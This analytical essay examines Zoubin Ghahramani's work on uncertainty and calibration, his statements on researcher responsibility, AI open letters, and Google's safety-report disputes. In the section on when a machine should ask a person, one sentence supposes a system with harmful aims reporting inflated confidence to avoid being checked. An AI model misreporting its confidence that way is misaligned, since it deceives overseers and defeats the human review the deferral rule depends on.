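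Jordan and Ghahramani are both concerned with uncertainty, although they tend to look for it in different places. In the interview, Jordan discussed AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose predictions can be biased when scientists use it for new kinds of question. His team's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which combines many predictions with a smaller number of real measurements. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of a million proteins have some property. Treating those predictions as real measurements gives a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. A laboratory then checks 400 of the proteins at random and finds the property in 160, where the model had predicted 120. The model missed 48 cases and raised 8 false alarms, so its predictions were too low by 10 points. The corrected estimate is 40%, with a margin of about 3.5 points. The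 laboratory results alone would have given 40% with a margin of 4.8 points, so the predictions still helped, even though on their own they gave a wrong estimate with a misleadingly small margin.

Ghahramani builds uncertainty into the model, while Jordan's method adds it afterwards from fresh measurements. Jordan's method doesn't require access to the network's internals or probabilities on its weights, and it is much easier to apply to a very large network. But it works for averages over many cases and needs reliable measurements of the same kind. It can't determine whether the shape ahead of a car is a pedestrian. For that, the car's own software needs to estimate how uncertain its prediction is.

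Ghahramani's insistence on uncertainty is close to Jordan's view of what a trustworthy system requires. His work on PaLM 2 suggests that he also supports building large general models, as Hassabis and Legg do. His position on AGI is unclear, because he neither defined it nor predicted when it would arrive in either the PaLM 2 announcement or his reported remarks from that week, and the 2026 show notes only list it as a topic. Without earlier and later statements to compare, there is no evidence that his view changed. Working for the same company as Hassabis is not evidence that he shares Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI.

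### Which claims are hype

Jordan blamed prominent figures in AI for sounding either exuberant or alarmist, and thought it demoralizing to tell people in their twenties that superintelligence will soon leave them nothing to do. Ghahramani has been more sparing in his criticism. At Oxford he praised deep learning and then listed its faults. In the PaLM 2 briefing he attacked only one popular idea, which his own company had encouraged a year earlier, that a bigger parameter count means a better model.

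He also promoted the next model, Gemini, writing in the announcement that it was already showing abilities with images and other media "never before seen in prior models". Gemini was still in training, so no outsider could check this claim. He was more careful about memory and planning, which he called "future innovations" that Gemini was built to enable. That expectation has held up well. By June 2026, Google DeepMind was devoting a podcast episode to AI agents that carry out research and delegate work to one another.

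## What he has said about the responsibility of researchers and companies

Ghahramani has said much less about researchers' and companies' responsibilities to the public than about how machines should reason. His statements on those responsibilities are short, and he made the main ones on behalf of a Cambridge research centre in 2016 and Google in 2023. His technical work is more directly relevant, because a machine that can estimate its own uncertainty can refer a decision to a person when that uncertainty is high.

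### From the Leverhulme Centre to PaLM 2

In January 2016, Ghahramani became deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cambridge founded with a £10 million grant. He wrote at the time that machines had come close to human ability at tasks such as translation and driving. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group quoted him as saying that people therefore had to understand where the field was heading and "ensure that research in machine intelligence continues to benefit humanity". He expected philosophers and social scientists to help computer scientists guide the technology. By saying "continues", he assumed that the research was already doing good, and he named no harm that worried him. He also didn't say what should happen if the philosophers advised against something the engineers wanted to build.

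At the centre's launch that October, he introduced a speech by Stephen Hawking, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016). Weller, a Cambridge colleague, led the centre's project on trust and transparency. Ghahramani was due to take up the same theme at that year's NIPS conference, where, according to NIPS's *People and machines*, he would explain how machine learning research could address social concerns such as transparency and interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reached its answer). In these years he treated public worry largely as a reason for more research. A Cambridge biography from that period shows that he kept the deputy directorship after joining Uber, so for a time he helped run a centre studying the effects of AI while directing AI research at a company that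 used it in its services.

In May 2023, writing for Google, he used "responsible" or "responsibly" three times in his announcement of PaLM 2. Google would "responsibly advance" its technology, it was committed to "responsible AI tools", and the newly merged Google DeepMind would "responsibly pave the way" for the next models. He does not say what an irresponsible release would look like. In 2016 he had presented the direction of the field as something people still had to work out, but in the announcement he writes as if Google already knows the direction and promises to follow it carefully. This difference may have more to do with the occasion than with him, since product announcements leave little room for open questions.

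He was more specific about two models. He said a small group of customers would be the first to try Med-PaLM 2, the medical version, to find "safe, helpful use cases". Gemini, the next model, would become available only after Google had "rigorously tested" it for safety. That commits Google to testing Gemini before release, but he didn't say who would judge the results or whether a bad result would stop the launch.

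Google also described PaLM 2's training data only in broad categories, such as web documents, books and code, which The Verge criticised. Ghahramani's announcement doesn't name the sources either. An author could not tell from these descriptions whether Google had used a particular book.

### The Royal Society's 2017 report

Ghahramani sat on the Royal Society's machine learning working group and was involved in the project before the working group existed. The Royal Society's *Project scope* lists him and Demis Hassabis in the core group of eight that met over the summer of 2015 to draft the project's terms. The core group limited the project's forecasts of applications to the next five to ten years. It also decided not to cover robotics, employment or automated government decisions in detail, because other bodies were studying them.

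The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017) came out in April, a month after Ghahramani moved to Uber, and lists the new job beside his name. Four of the 14 working group members had posts at Uber, Amazon or Google DeepMind. All of them took part as individuals and declared possible conflicts of interest. Since 14 people agreed on the text, its recommendations can't count as Ghahramani's own words.

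Much of the report's advice is about how Britain could make more use of machine learning. It recommends more open public data, more funding for master's and doctoral students, an immigration policy that lets researchers in, and school lessons on the main ideas of machine learning, including its ethical side. It also recommends that postgraduates in the field take relevant training in ethics, and that people working in machine learning know what the public thinks of it. Funders are encouraged to support research on matters that affect public trust, including interpretability, robustness, privacy and fairness, a list that closely resembles the topic of Ghahramani's talk at NIPS. A short passage on security and control calls for research on unintended consequences and on keeping systems under the control of their rightful users. Although the project did not cover employment, the report calls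 for society to give "urgent consideration" to sharing the benefits.

The working group's most debatable recommendation is that there should be no single governance structure for all of machine learning. Each sector should handle its own problems, under its existing regulator where it has one. This was reasonable when one program read X-rays and another priced car insurance, since a medical regulator knows far more about X-rays than a general AI regulator would. It fits PaLM 2 less well, because Google put versions of that one model into email, medical question answering and malware analysis. A fault in the model could reach several sectors at once, and no sector's regulator would be responsible for the model itself. The working group could hardly have designed rules for such a product in 2017, but its advice needs revising for general-purpose models.

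### The open letters

The public letters of the period went further than the Royal Society on long-term danger, though the first was mild. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released it in January 2015. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the early signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, among them all three founders of DeepMind. The signatories called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and insisted that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, and credited probabilistic methods, Ghahramani's speciality, with helping to bring the different branches of AI together.

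The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists 86 prominent signatories, including Weller but not Ghahramani. The letter has more than 11,000 signatures, so he may have signed it without being listed.

Ghahramani probably did not sign the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and Shane Legg signed it, as did David Duvenaud, who had worked with Ghahramani on the Automatic Statistician. Ghahramani's name is not among the hundreds displayed on the statement's page in October 2024. The page has a button for showing more names, but his would probably have been among those displayed, since they include two Google vice presidents, Jay Yagnik and Yossi Matias.

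A third letter, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), warned the United Nations that August about weapons that choose their targets without human control. It was for founders of AI and robotics companies, and Ghahramani was one. It lists Gary Marcus for Geometric Intelligence, which he and Ghahramani had co-founded, but does not list Ghahramani. By then Uber owned the company and employed Ghahramani, and one founder's signature may have seemed enough.

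In his surviving texts and reported remarks, Ghahramani says almost nothing about catastrophic risk, either to warn of it or to dismiss it. The absence of his signature from the 2023 statement doesn't show what he thinks, because he may have disagreed with the wording, disliked open letters, or not been asked to sign. Signing isn't a reliable guide to conduct either, since the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed and went on building more powerful models.

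### When a machine should ask a person

Ghahramani has argued at length for a more ordinary kind of safety. The Royal Society reported that at one of its conferences he recommended probabilistic modelling as a framework for building systems that reason about uncertainty. Such a system can act when it is sure enough, given how serious a mistake would be, and ask otherwise.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Ghahramani. Suppose a wrong decision costs 100, in whatever unit, and asking a person costs 5. If the system is right with probability *p*, acting alone costs 100 × (1 − *p*) on average. It should therefore act alone only if

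100 × (1 − *p*) < 5, which means *p* > 0.95.

For a system that is 97% confident, the expected loss is 3 from acting and 5 from asking, so it acts. But if it is right only 80% of the time when it reports 97% confidence, acting loses 20 on average. Over 1,000 such decisions, it will lose 20,000 when it could have lost 5,000. The fault lies in the stated confidence. The decision rule is fine, and choosing better values for the losses would not have helped. This is why calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, matters for safety.

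Besides being calibrated, the system needs to tell easy cases from hard ones. Suppose it gets 99% of 800 easy cases right and 70% of 200 hard ones, or 93.2% overall. If it reports 93.2% for every case, it is perfectly calibrated, but it falls below the threshold each time and asks 1,000 questions, at a cost of 5,000. If it can tell the two groups apart, it acts on the easy cases, which costs 800 in mistakes, and asks about the hard ones, which costs 1,000, for a total of 1,800. Hard cases are often unlike the training data, so Ghahramani's model uncertainty, the doubt that comes from limited knowledge, should be most useful there.

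The person can be wrong too. If she makes a mistake in 4% of cases, asking costs 9 rather than 5, and the threshold drops to 91%. She may also stop paying attention after the first hundred questions. Sometimes there is no time to ask. In Ghahramani's example of a car with a possible pedestrian ahead, the software would need a safe default, such as braking. If a mistake costs 10,000, the system must be more than 99.95% sure before it acts alone. At that level it should make about one mistake in 2,000 decisions, so testers would need many thousands of cases to find out whether its confidence was justified.

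Good calibration does not improve a system's aims. A program that picks targets for fraud may be right nine times out of ten when it is 90% confident, and that calibration makes it more dangerous. A system with harmful aims might also report 99% confidence to avoid being checked, whatever probability it had calculated. The rule for asking works only if the system reports its doubts honestly and somebody has given it acceptable goals.

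Someone also has to choose the costs. Suppose a mistake costs 100, of which the company bears only 20 and its customers and other people bear the rest. The company's threshold is now 75%, so a well-calibrated system that is 80% sure will act alone. On average, this costs the company 4, a little less than asking, and costs everyone else 16. More accurate probabilities would not correct this, though liability for the full damage might.

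### Caution from an interested party

The main criticism of Ghahramani's remarks on responsibility is based on the same conflict of interest. He is a senior executive at a company competing to build the systems he wants people to handle carefully. Promises to be careful help sell such systems to hospitals and businesses and may persuade governments that stricter rules are unnecessary, so a listener can reasonably discount those promises.

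The reply is a good one for the technical argument, because Ghahramani was making the case for machines that represent uncertainty before Uber or Google employed him, and anyone can check the mathematics without trusting him. The reply is much weaker for the promises in the PaLM 2 announcement. Outsiders can tell whether Google tests its models rigorously only if the company publishes enough evidence, soon enough to be useful.

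The timing of such evidence was disputed in 2025. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul the year before. Developers who signed promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to be open about how they did so, with an exception for sensitive commercial information. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, without a safety report. It published a six-page summary about three weeks later. That August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. A company spokesperson told TIME that it was fulfilling them and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

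The answer doesn't fully address the complaint, which was largely about when the public got to see the results. A model can pass every test and still be released weeks before users have any means of judging it. Google's better defence is that the commitments set no deadline for publication. The parliamentarians therefore had a stronger case that Google had gone against the purpose of its promise than that it had broken the wording. Calling the release experimental is a poor excuse, since people were already using the model.

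All of this concerns the company's conduct. The answer came from a spokesperson, and there is no known statement by Ghahramani on the complaint or evidence that he decided when the report would appear. In 2023 he promised that Google would test the first Gemini for safety before releasing it, but he did not promise to publish the results.
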